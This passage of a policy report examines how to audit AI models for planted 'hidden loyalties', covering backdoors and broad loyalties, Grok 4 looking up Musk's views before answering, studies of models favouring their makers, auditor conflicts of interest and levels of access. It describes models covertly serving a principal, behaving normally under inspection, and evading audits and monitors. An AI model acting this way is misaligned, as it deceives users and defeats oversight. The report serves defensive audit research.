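# Auditing AI models for hidden loyalties: who should do it, and what access and tools they need

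## What a hidden loyalty is and what an audit must establish

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions in response to a request. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training using text and other examples, called the training data. Nobody writes this behaviour down as rules, so people can't tell whose interests the model serves by reading through it.

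A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance the interests of one person, company or state. Many researchers call this a "secret loyalty" and call whoever benefits the "principal". The concern grows as people give these systems more work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a figure of 64% for the share of US federal employees who use AI daily or several times a week. It gives hypothetical examples of intelligence analysts relying on a system that always underrates one adversary, and ministers reading briefings that favour a foreign government. Auditing a model for hidden loyalties means looking for such a disposition before people rely on the model, or while they do.

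The word "loyalty" implies no feelings. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, who built the first test models with a narrow loyalty, define it as a shift in probabilities. Take a principal A and an activation condition c, the circumstances in which the loyalty shows. Write P for the model under suspicion and P₀ for the same model before anyone tampered with it. Then

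$$P(\text{output favours } A \mid c) > P_0(\text{output favours } A \mid c)$$

while the two probabilities stay about equal whenever c is absent. The definition is clean, but an auditor rarely has P₀, because nobody hands over a certified untampered copy. In practice a matched control has to stand in for it: the auditor repeats the same test with a different principal, or on a model without the loyalty, to see what normal behaviour looks like.

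### Two dimensions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) sorts loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. At the narrow end, a loyalty activates only on a single password, and at the broad end, the model checks every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The model's actions range from one fixed output to whatever it judges useful in the situation.

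A backdoor is narrow in both its trigger and its behavior. For example, an office assistant might translate letters faithfully but always drop the last paragraph when a letter contains a certain odd phrase.

A political bias activates in many contexts but leaves the model few decisions to make. For example, a homework helper might describe one party's record slightly more warmly whenever politics comes up. Banerjee and Aarne rate this the least worrying kind of subversion because anyone who asks enough political questions will see the slant, though they add that people disagree about what "neutral" would be. Bias can also come from the training data without anyone intending it. It counts as a hidden loyalty only if someone planted it for a principal's benefit.

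A broad loyalty is wide on both dimensions. Suppose a town council uses an assistant for all its paperwork, and the assistant is secretly loyal to a local building firm. It summarises the firm's bids generously, finds faults in rivals' bids, and proposes a meeting date when the firm's main critic is away. No particular phrase triggers this behaviour, and each act has an innocent explanation. The assistant does nothing unusual while an inspector is reading its work.

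A model can also combine a backdoor with a broad loyalty. For example, it may behave normally until it sees a password and from then on do whatever it works out would help its principal. Lamerton and Roger place their own test models between the two, because a kind of situation activates them rather than a fixed string.

A loyalty's position on this map determines what an auditor can find. Some established methods for catching backdoors search for a shortcut between one input and one output, and a broad loyalty may contain no such shortcut. But a broad loyalty affects the model's behavior often, so it may show up as a bias across thousands of conversations. A narrow loyalty leaves almost nothing to observe unless the tester happens to meet the condition that triggers it.

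### Disclosed loyalties and accidental ones

An airline's chatbot that recommends the airline's own flights, and tells customers so, also has a loyalty, but customers can take it into account. Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like this one, or like a directive in a developer's published specification of how its model should behave. Those remedies work only if someone knows about the loyalty. When operators, users and auditors don't, it has to be detected by technical means.

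The other distinction is between planted dispositions and misalignment, the general term for a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes the origin of a motivation from its content, which people often conflate. An employee who tampers with training data to make a model serve him has planted a loyalty, while an extremist who slips an ideology into the data has planted a motivation that is not a loyalty to anyone. A badly designed reward during training might accidentally make a model loyal to the company's chief executive. A drive for self-preservation could arise without anyone planting it, and it would not be a loyalty to anyone either.

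Only the employee's case fits the definition of a hidden loyalty. Accidental loyalties still matter to an auditor because they can look identical from outside. The essay gives two reasons to expect some. A model that has learned who made it needs only a simple further step to favour its maker, and its training data contains many people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, a loyalty planted on purpose will also be easier to pass off as an accident.

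A hidden loyalty that someone plants can be harder to catch than one that arises in training, because a human planter, unlike a training process, can study the auditor's methods and keep adjusting the model until it passes. But a planter also has to get into the developer's systems, may leave traces in logs and data, and can be deterred by the threat of punishment.

### Grok 4, July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI launched the model Grok 4 in July 2025. On 11 July the software developer Simon Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, printed the log of the model's reasoning. Grok first searched the social network X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, with the note that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". In a log in Engadget's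 *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, the model wrote more bluntly that, as it was a product of xAI, "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango. Grok did not search this way every time. When another user asked the Israel question, it looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", it ran ordinary searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides.

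The obvious place to look for a cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Willison got Grok to print it and found an instruction to look for sources representing all parties, but no mention of Musk. His best guess was that the model had learned that it was Grok, built by xAI, which Musk owns, and that this often led its reasoning to Musk's opinions. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

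xAI gave much the same account on 15 July. Asked what it thinks, the company explained, the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, and then searches for what xAI or Musk said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. Two days earlier, as The Decoder reported, a developer's comment in the prompt had already called the behaviour wrong for a truth-seeking AI and promised a fix to the underlying model.

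So the deference was real, and xAI had not disclosed it. The company advertised a truth-seeking model, and outsiders learned of the deference by reading logs. Those logs don't establish whether anyone intended it. Someone who wanted a covert mouthpiece probably wouldn't have let the model show its searches to paying customers, or built it so that a small change of wording stopped the deference. But a model that someone had rewarded during training for agreeing with Musk could have produced the same log. To determine intent, an investigator would need the training data and the company's internal records. The public had only xAI's own explanation, and xAI had not released even a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

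In an earlier Grok episode, there was less doubt that the behavior was deliberate. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts that xAI's head of engineering said a modified system prompt had made Grok refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An auditor with access to the prompt could find such an edit in minutes, which is a good reason to include the prompt, as well as the model, in the scope of an audit.

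Finke and Casper's experiment shows how faint such a lean can be. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies' (p < 10⁻⁵). Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such effect. On a scale from 0 (no partiality to the maker) to 1 (total partiality), xAI's models scored 0.15, which nobody would notice in ordinary use. Finke and Casper leave open whether the lean was deliberate, a side effect of choices the developers made for other reasons, or a form of misalignment.

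### Who might plant one

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers of American models. States have money, hacking skill and the means to recruit insiders, and their main deterrent is the diplomatic damage from getting caught. An employee may act for such a state, or out of ideology or a grudge. Engineers who work on training already have access to the data and the weights, though they risk prosecution.

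The two authors rate insiders in general as "moderately likely", but they worry more about executives. A chief executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The developer as a company is a separate candidate, since it controls the whole process and profits from a model that protects its reputation. The developer's own government is another. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* counts government officials among the plausible principals, and notes that a model could serve an office, such as the US presidency, instead of a particular person.

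The person who plants a hidden loyalty need not be the principal it serves. An employee paid by a foreign intelligence service could plant a loyalty to that state, and an eager subordinate could plant one to a chief executive who never asked for it. Several people on this list would also normally commission or supervise the audit.

### Whether present models could sustain a broad loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not yet capable of a sophisticated loyalty, in which a model schemes for its principal without any trigger, adapts to avoid detection and stays loyal across very different situations. They think current models lack the necessary intelligence, agency and situational awareness (a grasp of what they are and where they are running), but may acquire them in the near future. Kwon and colleagues sound more urgent. They say people can already take models whose weights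 anyone can download and train in loyalties that evade query-only audits. But they have shown this only for narrow loyalties, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

For a broad loyalty to work, the model needs to have information about who the principal is and roughly what would help them, which current models have for any prominent person, company or state. It must also keep acting on that information in situations its trainer never foresaw. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* identifies a difficulty with this: the planter has to give the model exactly one intended goal and be confident that it took. This is a version of the alignment problem, which developers themselves have not solved. Lamerton and Roger's results are weak evidence that a planter can do it, since in their tests a loyalty to one politician almost never spilled over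 to others, but they tested only one rehearsed kind of situation. The loyalty must also stay hidden from people who can read the model's reasoning and test it as often as they like, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet today.

Models therefore do not yet seem able to conceal a loyalty strategically, but that is a poor reason to put off an audit. The bias that Finke and Casper measured appears across a wide range of stories and requires no scheming, and a developer could deliberately create one in current models. Banerjee and Aarne also say that a simple backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, so an auditor cannot assume that a clean result still applies to a more capable successor.

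### Four questions for the auditor

An audit has to establish whether the model has a hidden loyalty, to whom, when the loyalty affects its behavior, and who put it there. How much of this an auditor can establish depends on the access the developer gives them. With query-only (black-box) access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Access to internals (white-box access) also lets them examine or compute on the model's weights and its internal activity while it runs.

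Researchers can read a model's internal activity with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks the activity down into many separate features, some of which a person can recognise as concepts. To measure how well a method works, researchers plant a known hidden behaviour in a test model (also "model organism") and count how often auditors find it.

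It is best to ask whether a model has a hidden loyalty and to whom at the same time. The candidates form a finite list that an auditor can mostly draw up in advance, which makes a loyalty easier to look for than an arbitrary hidden goal. The auditor can run one scenario many times, change only the name of the party who stands to gain, and see whether one name gets special treatment. It is harder to find out when the model acts on the loyalty. A test that never meets the activation condition will find nothing, whether or not the loyalty exists. Even knowing the condition may not be enough. In Lamerton and Roger's query-only audits, auditors who knew the condition but not the principal still found nothing. Detection rose only when they also knew the principal, and then only modestly.

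An auditor cannot determine from a model's behaviour alone who gave it a hidden loyalty, though behaviour can make one explanation more plausible than another. For example, a model may favour a famous founder because of a quirk in its training data, but a loyalty that seems designed to evade tests suggests that someone put it there deliberately. To identify who was responsible, the auditor needs access logs, the training data and the history of changes to both the data and the weights. The developer, which may itself be the suspect, keeps those records.

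## Choosing an auditor with no stake in the answer

An honest, skilled auditor can still leave someone off the list of suspects because that person approves the budget. That omission can decide the result of an audit for hidden loyalties. When Lamerton and Roger's direct questions named the politician the model was loyal to, between 10% and 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the size of the model. An auditor who refused to ask about that politician would have received no such answers.

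### Who could end up auditing themselves

Whether an auditor has a conflict of interest depends on the principal as well as the auditor. If the developer is American, three public bodies are obvious candidates to audit it: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department; the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government; and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

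In the table, "own" means the auditor belongs to the principal, so it would be looking for a loyalty to its own side. "Depends" means the principal controls something the auditor needs. "Clear" means the auditor has no standing tie to the principal, though a bribe or a spy could create one at any auditor.

| Auditor | Developer or its executives | President and executive branch | Leaders of Congress | A rival developer | A foreign state |
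|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal audit team | Own | Depends (employer's contracts and licences) | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Firm the developer pays | Depends (fees, access) | Depends if it also sells to agencies | Clear | Depends if the rival is a client too | Clear |
| Rival developer | Clear, but gains from a bad result | Depends (contracts and licences) | Clear | Own | Clear |
| Executive-branch body (CAISI) | Clear if the law guarantees access | Own | Depends (budget) | Clear | Clear |
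| Legislative body (GAO or a new one) | Clear if the law guarantees access | Depends (security clearances) | Own | Clear | Clear |
| University or nonprofit | Depends (access, sometimes fees) | Depends if it takes federal grants | Clear | Depends if the rival funds it | Clear |
| Foreign or international institute (UK AISI) | Depends (access) | Depends (relations with Washington) | Clear | Clear | Own, if its government is the principal |

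For a British developer, UK AISI would move to the executive-branch row, because British ministers would then be the home government.

No auditor is independent of every principal a model might secretly serve. Loyalty to the executive branch is the hardest to find an independent auditor for, because almost every candidate either belongs to that branch or needs something from it. The exception is a university or nonprofit that takes no federal money, but it needs the developer's permission to examine anything beyond the public product. Loyalty to a foreign state is the easiest, because nearly every candidate in the table would be glad to expose it.

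A rival developer is unusually well placed to audit a model because it has the skills and the computers, and it wants to find a hidden loyalty. But that motive also biases it towards finding one where none exists, and the audit would expose a competitor's trade secrets to it. A rival's finding is therefore a good reason for someone else to investigate before anyone reaches a verdict.

### The developer's own auditors

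Companies in other industries employ internal auditors who report to the board of directors instead of to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for an AI developer to do this. The developer can staff the team with its own employees, contract the whole team from outside, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. An in-house team can see the most sensitive material with the least risk of a leak, but people outside the company have less reason to trust the team. Gomez and colleagues see the most advantages in the third option, because the chief audit executive can decide which material each specialist sees.

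*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal so far for outside audits of AI developers, concludes that an internal audit team is too dependent to give credible assurance on its own. For hidden loyalties, that seems right when the suspect is the chief executive but too harsh when it is anyone else. A board wants to know if an engineer has planted a loyalty to a foreign intelligence service, and an internal team with full access has the best chance of catching it. But reporting to the board achieves little if the suspect is a founder who dominates it. Banerjee and Aarne point to Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as companies where concentrated power met too little accountability.

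Internal auditors can also keep the records that an outsider will later need. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It plans to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Records like these could help show who planted a loyalty, as long as the person under suspicion can't edit them and an outside auditor can get a copy.

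The AI that searches the records needs checking too. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. If someone has planted a loyalty across a developer's models, the monitor may have the same loyalty as the model it checks. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, cites an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a safety filter without weakening the filter enough for testers to notice. The summary advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems being evaluated. An outside auditor who runs the whole investigation with the developer's own model loses some independence, regardless of who pays for the audit.

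### The argument against leaving it to the executive branch

Governments already run AI testing bodies, but *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues against having them audit models for hidden loyalties. A second version, credited to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, differs in some details.

1. Officials in every branch of government rely on the same few models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. Congressional offices mostly use the ordinary commercial products.
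2. The executive branch has every reason to look for a loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, since either would work against it. It has no such reason to look for a loyalty to the president or to one of the president's officials.
3. Every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models sits inside the executive branch.
4. The executive branch has great leverage over developers. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, and other agencies bring antitrust cases and decide which products are secure enough for the government to buy.
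5. Nobody has to give an order. A company whose business depends on an evaluator's verdict learns what the evaluator likes and supplies it.
6. Evaluation is therefore "dual-use". The access that lets the government check a model for hidden loyalties also gives it a way to shape the model.
7. So Congress should create an evaluator that doesn't answer to the president.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and what governments have published fits it. Banerjee and Aarne cite two government tests that can detect systematic political bias: CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a State Department benchmark for Chinese Communist Party narratives. Both test for bias towards a foreign rival. This is weak evidence, because Chinese models are the obvious place for any American agency to start, whatever its motives.

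The third premise is too strong as the Foundation states it, because the British institute and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research evaluate frontier models. The premise does hold for US government institutions, and the outside evaluators work on terms that developers can withdraw. The Foundation also describes the executive's evaluations as classified, but not all of them can be, since work on DeepSeek has been published.

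The Foundation cites the pandemic as evidence that officials use their leverage. The Biden White House pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation, and two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them in Murthy v. Missouri because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and never decided whether the pressure was lawful. The episode shows that an administration will pressure private companies over content. But people could see that their posts had been removed. A hidden loyalty would be a considerably bigger request, because engineers would have to build it, keep quiet about it and risk their careers.

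The sixth premise conflates the technical ability to change a model with the influence that comes from judging it. An evaluator who can only send questions, or only read the weights, can't directly change the model that the public uses. But if an agency can reject a model for reasons it doesn't publish, the developer will adjust the model until the agency approves it, and some of those adjustments may favour the people running the agency. Moving the evaluator to another branch of government would help, as would publishing the criteria in advance and recording every change that a developer makes in response to a government test.

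The executive should still test models. An army that buys a model to read intelligence reports has to know whether a foreign state has already compromised it, and the Foundation accepts that any administration will and should review the models it deploys. The argument supports adding a second evaluator to ask the question the executive is likely to skip.

### Would Congress do better?

The Foundation suggests the new evaluator could be part of GAO or a new body with similar protection from the president. Dillingham and colleagues suggest an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment. Either way, the evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that agencies use, including the commercial versions. It would check whether they are loyal to the law and the Constitution above any executive branch official, and report to Congress and, where possible, to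 the public.

Testing whether a model is "loyal to the Constitution" is hard because people disagree about what the Constitution requires. An evaluator could avoid that dispute with a narrower test. They could give the model an inspector's report that criticises a cabinet secretary, ask for a summary, and repeat this many times, changing only the secretary's name and party. If the summaries are milder for one name, the evaluator has a reason to investigate.

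Political control is the most serious objection to an auditor that answers to Congress. Congressional leaders have little reason to fund a search for loyalty to the president when they belong to the president's party, and may be too keen to find it when they don't. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even ordinary tests for political bias easily become politicised. Congress can also shut such a body down, as it did in 1995 when it cut off the Office of Technology Assessment's funding. GAO has lasted much longer, and its head serves a single fifteen-year term, but the president nominates that person. A model's hidden loyalty could also be to congressional leaders themselves, and a body that answers to them is badly placed to check for it.

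The evaluator could protect itself somewhat by fixing the list of principals before testing starts and including leaders of both parties. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of pre-registration for audits in general. Pre-registration makes a selective search harder, but it doesn't help if Congress refuses to fund the evaluator.

Dillingham and colleagues don't discuss pay, clearances or budget in either version, practical obstacles any of which could make the plan fail. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating frontier AI for safety. A congressional office would have to recruit from that group against companies that pay far more than the government does. UK AISI reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which suggests that money can solve much of this problem. CAISI works with much less.

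Security clearances are harder to get around. Some of the most worrying uses of AI are on classified military and intelligence systems, and the executive branch decides who may see classified information. An evaluator working for Congress would therefore need permission from the people it was checking. It could still do useful work without clearances, because most offices use the commercial products. But if the classified version of a model differs from the commercial one, a clean result for the commercial version is only weak evidence that the classified version is clean.

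The Foundation expects some developers to welcome regular audits, because a company that submits to them could tell an official who asked for a hidden loyalty that somebody would find it. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this isn't true yet. Until auditors have better access and tools, a well-advised official would know that the company was bluffing.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Philanthropists and the developers themselves provide most of the money for outside AI testing. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who compete for a developer's business will rubber-stamp its models, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Many of these critics have a stake in the subject too, because they work for organisations that perform such tests or would like to, and if anything that makes their criticism of the current arrangement more convincing.

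The simplest safeguard is a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, requires this in its first standard, AEF-1. Even then, a paid auditor will want next year's contract, and a nonprofit that charges nothing will want early access to the next model, which the developer can refuse without giving a reason.

Other professions limit how much an auditor may earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. If every client pays the same amount, an auditor needs at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. There are few frontier developers, and not all of them hire outside testers, so a specialist firm would break the limit almost immediately. To earn $3 million from one developer under a 10% limit, it would need $30 million in total fees, most of it from other work. Large accounting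 and security firms could easily meet the limit, but they employ few people who know how to look for a hidden loyalty. They would probably have to subcontract the most important part of the audit to the same specialists the limit was meant to keep independent.

**Pooled fees.** Developers could instead pay into a common fund that someone else uses to hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues list several versions, including a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy run by an independent body, and payment by insurers or business customers. In an audit for hidden loyalties, whoever runs the fund may also have a stake in the answer. A regulator usually belongs to the executive branch, and an industry association belongs to the developers. An independent body with a fixed levy looks better than either, provided that neither the regulator nor the association can cut the levy after an unwelcome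 finding.

Brundage and colleagues also see promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. This incentive works better for accidents than for hidden loyalties. If a model subtly biases its advice in favour of a principal, nobody notices the resulting losses, so nobody files a claim. Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured company, which would include a loyalty planted by its chief executive.

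A common fund does little good if the developer still picks the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. A third party could instead keep a public register of each auditor's clients, funders and shareholdings, exclude those with a conflict of interest involving the principals in question, and pick one of the rest at random. The weakness is that the pool of auditors is small. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. If only three organisations qualify, each knows it will soon audit the same developer again.

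**Rotation.** Limiting how many years an auditor may serve one developer gives the auditor less reason to please that developer, and the next auditor may question something the last one had come to accept. But each change requires another organisation to learn the developer's systems and see its secrets. A sensible compromise would be to replace the lead auditor on a schedule and pass on the full test records, so each new one can rerun some of the old tests.

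Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on alternative payment schemes. They don't pick one, but they want progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 that will cover how to fund independent evaluators working inside developers and how to protect their independence. Anthropic can contribute practical experience, but a developer shouldn't make the final decision on how its own evaluators are paid.

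Individuals have conflicts of interest too, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them, and employees of a private company can't always sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also want a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, though recent employees could still do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead. An audit for hidden loyalties should go further and bar anyone who worked on training the model from examining that training, however long ago they left, because they might have planted the loyalty.

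### One trusted auditor or several with opposed interests

Relying on a single auditor is risky, however well its independence is protected, because whoever captured it would have captured the whole auditing system. A person ambitious enough to plant a loyalty in a major model would certainly try. A single auditor would still be simpler to set up, would develop deep expertise, and would be the only outside organisation handling the developer's secrets. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, lists alignment audits among its remedies and also recommends spreading power among several actors.

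Several auditors may also find more. If each one detects a given loyalty with probability $d$, and their failures have nothing to do with one another, then the chance that at least one of $k$ auditors finds it is

$$1 - (1 - d)^k$$

With $d = 0.3$, at least one of three auditors would find the loyalty about 66% of the time. False alarms add up in the same way, so if each auditor wrongly flags 5% of clean models, the three together will flag about 14%.

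In practice, different auditors will often fail for the same reason. Lamerton and Roger's five query-only techniques all failed when the auditor didn't know the principal, so three auditors using them would all have found nothing if their lists of suspects left out the right politician. Hiring another auditor helps most when the new one is willing to suspect somebody the others wouldn't.

This suggests choosing auditors by their conflicts of interest. Suppose a federal agency wants to buy an American model. CAISI has no conflict involving foreign states or rival companies, and none involving the developer if the law guarantees access. A nonprofit with no federal or industry money has no conflict involving the president or Congress. On paper, for every principal in the table, at least one of the two has no conflict. But the developer could shut the nonprofit out at any time, leaving only CAISI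 to look for a loyalty to the president. That is the best argument for a congressional evaluator. It would have its own conflicts, but a law could give it access that neither the developer nor the president could easily withdraw.

Auditors with opposed interests shouldn't have to agree on a joint report, because the likely compromise is to leave out whatever embarrasses one of them. Each should publish its own conclusions and the list of principals it tested for. An accusation should count only when a second auditor has reproduced the finding from the recorded method, which guards against unfounded accusations from a rival or a hostile politician. A clean result should cover a principal only if an auditor with no stake in the answer tested for it.

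Shared testing has some precedent. In July 2025 nine participants, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, announced a joint evaluation of AI agents. The participants are mostly friendly governments, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether adversaries could do the same. Brundage and colleagues know of no Chinese model that a third party tested before release.

### Who tests for loyalties now

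Hardly anyone seems to audit AI models for hidden loyalties, at least in public. The closest published work is by researchers outside government. Finke and Casper tested deployed models, but only for loyalty to their makers, and Lamerton and Roger tested models they had built themselves. Lamerton's organisation, Formation Research, plans to package auditing tools for others to use, according to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a 2026 hackathon whose participants worked on five research topics drawn from the paper by Kwon and colleagues.

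Developers' system cards now contain long sections on alignment. The abstract of Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists investigations of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), sabotage capability, evaluation awareness and model welfare, among "many other factors". It doesn't list loyalty to a particular person, company or state. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. The audit measured self-serving bias, which had fallen to a new low and now consisted mostly of a reluctance to disparage Anthropic. This is roughly a test of loyalty to the developer, and it is good that Anthropic runs it, but it doesn't cover loyalty to the chief executive, the president or any foreign state.

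A general finding about alignment doesn't settle whether a model has a hidden loyalty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", but Pistillo and colleagues say that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Under the goals archived in its *Previous goals*, Anthropic also checked a sample of its later-stage training data for serious conflicts with Claude's published constitution. It no longer does so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The check was meant to catch conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so it offers little assurance if Claude is the model with the hidden loyalty.

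Government institutes tell the public less. Brundage and colleagues say that governments rarely publish reports on AI assessments and that UK AISI is the most open. When outside evaluators get confidential information from developers, they mostly use it to study biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception. The Foundation for American Innovation states that no independent third party audits models for loyalty to the executive branch. No published test by a developer or a government institute has surfaced to contradict this, though someone may have run one privately. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* urges developers to add tests for loyalty to specific principals to their internal audits, which suggests that such tests weren't routine in 2026.

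An agency about to buy a model can act without waiting for Congress. It can ask the developer which principals it has tested the model for loyalty to, and request the results of the same tests with the names swapped. It can also pay a university to run a comparison like Finke and Casper's, with politicians and officials in place of companies. This requires only ordinary access to the product, but it would probably miss a narrow loyalty.

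## What auditors find at each level of access

A university that tests a public chatbot by swapping politicians' names in its questions has close to the least access an auditor can have. A developer can grant five more kinds of access, which can be roughly ordered from least to most extensive.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal about a loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Use the product as a customer does | A lean that shows in ordinary use, and whom it favours |
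| Queries with safeguards off and visible reasoning | Hold conversations the product would block, write the start of an answer, read the model's reasoning | Loyal behaviour behind a filter, and slips about the principal or the activation condition |
| Earlier versions of the model | Run one test on the old model and the new one | Whether a lean is new, and roughly when it arrived |
| Weights and internal activity | Examine, alter or retrain a copy | Concepts at work in a suspicious answer, and inputs that set off hidden behaviour |
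| Training data | Search and sample the examples | Planted examples, which may name the principal and show the condition |
| Change logs and staff interviews | Trace each change to a person and a reason | Who planted the loyalty, and whether they meant to |

A higher level of access doesn't necessarily include the lower ones. An investigator may get the logs without permission to run the model, or the weights without the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser scheme of black-box and white-box access, with degrees of grey-box access for a partial view of the internals. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results, which on its own doesn't let an auditor run tests on the model.

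### What each rung adds

Public queries are enough to find a loyalty that affects ordinary use, as Finke and Casper's comparison of corporate news stories showed. But the auditor is testing the model together with the developer's standing instructions and filters that block some questions and answers. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. If a filter blocks the loyal answers during the audit, the auditor sees no sign of the loyalty, but an agency that later runs the same model without the filter will still get those answers.

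With the safeguards off, the auditor can hold conversations that a filter would have stopped. They can also do things a chat product doesn't allow, such as writing the first words of the model's answer (a "prefill"), having it continue plain text with no chat format, or letting it write the user's next message. Researchers usually count all of these as black-box methods, so published results for black-box auditing often depend on much more access than a customer has.

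Many current models write out visible reasoning before they answer, and outsiders found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions by reading this text. Suspicious reasoning gives auditors a good lead, but finding nothing suspicious proves little. Casper and colleagues note that the reasons a language model gives for a decision tend not to match how it reached the decision.

An earlier version of the model is the nearest thing most auditors will get to the untampered copy P₀ in the definition of a loyalty. If the new version favours a minister and last year's doesn't, the auditor knows which months of records to ask for. The comparison fails if someone planted the loyalty before the earlier version existed, or if the auditor compares the two versions only on everyday conversation. Lamerton and Roger found that, on ordinary chats, their main test models' word-by-word predictions differed from those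 of the untouched models by less than 0.006 nats, where zero means identical predictions. An auditor therefore has to compare the two versions in situations where the principal has something to gain.

An auditor who holds the weights can run every query test without the developer's filters. Casper and colleagues describe how the auditor can also calculate the effect of small changes to an input, and use this to search for an input that triggers a behaviour instead of guessing one. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, or train a copy further to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns. These methods help to find the activation condition, which a query-only auditor most often lacks.

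They also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics than any number of inoffensive answers. This argument rarely carries over to hidden loyalties, because any large model will have internal activity that corresponds to a famous politician. Finding that activity is not evidence of loyalty, so the auditor has to show that it influences answers in which the politician should play no part.

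Training data can expose a loyalty even if the auditor never triggers it. In a research exercise, the people who hand over the data want a fair test. A developer under suspicion may not, so the auditor, rather than the developer, should draw the sample from the whole dataset.

Change logs and interviews are the only level of access that can establish who was responsible, but none of the experiments below measured what they add. A log might show that an engineer added four hundred conversations about one senator after the last review, and an interview might show that a manager asked for them. Casper and colleagues write more generally that documentation can show why developers chose one design over another, and that internal test reports show how developers responded to earlier warnings.

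### Four teams and one planted objective

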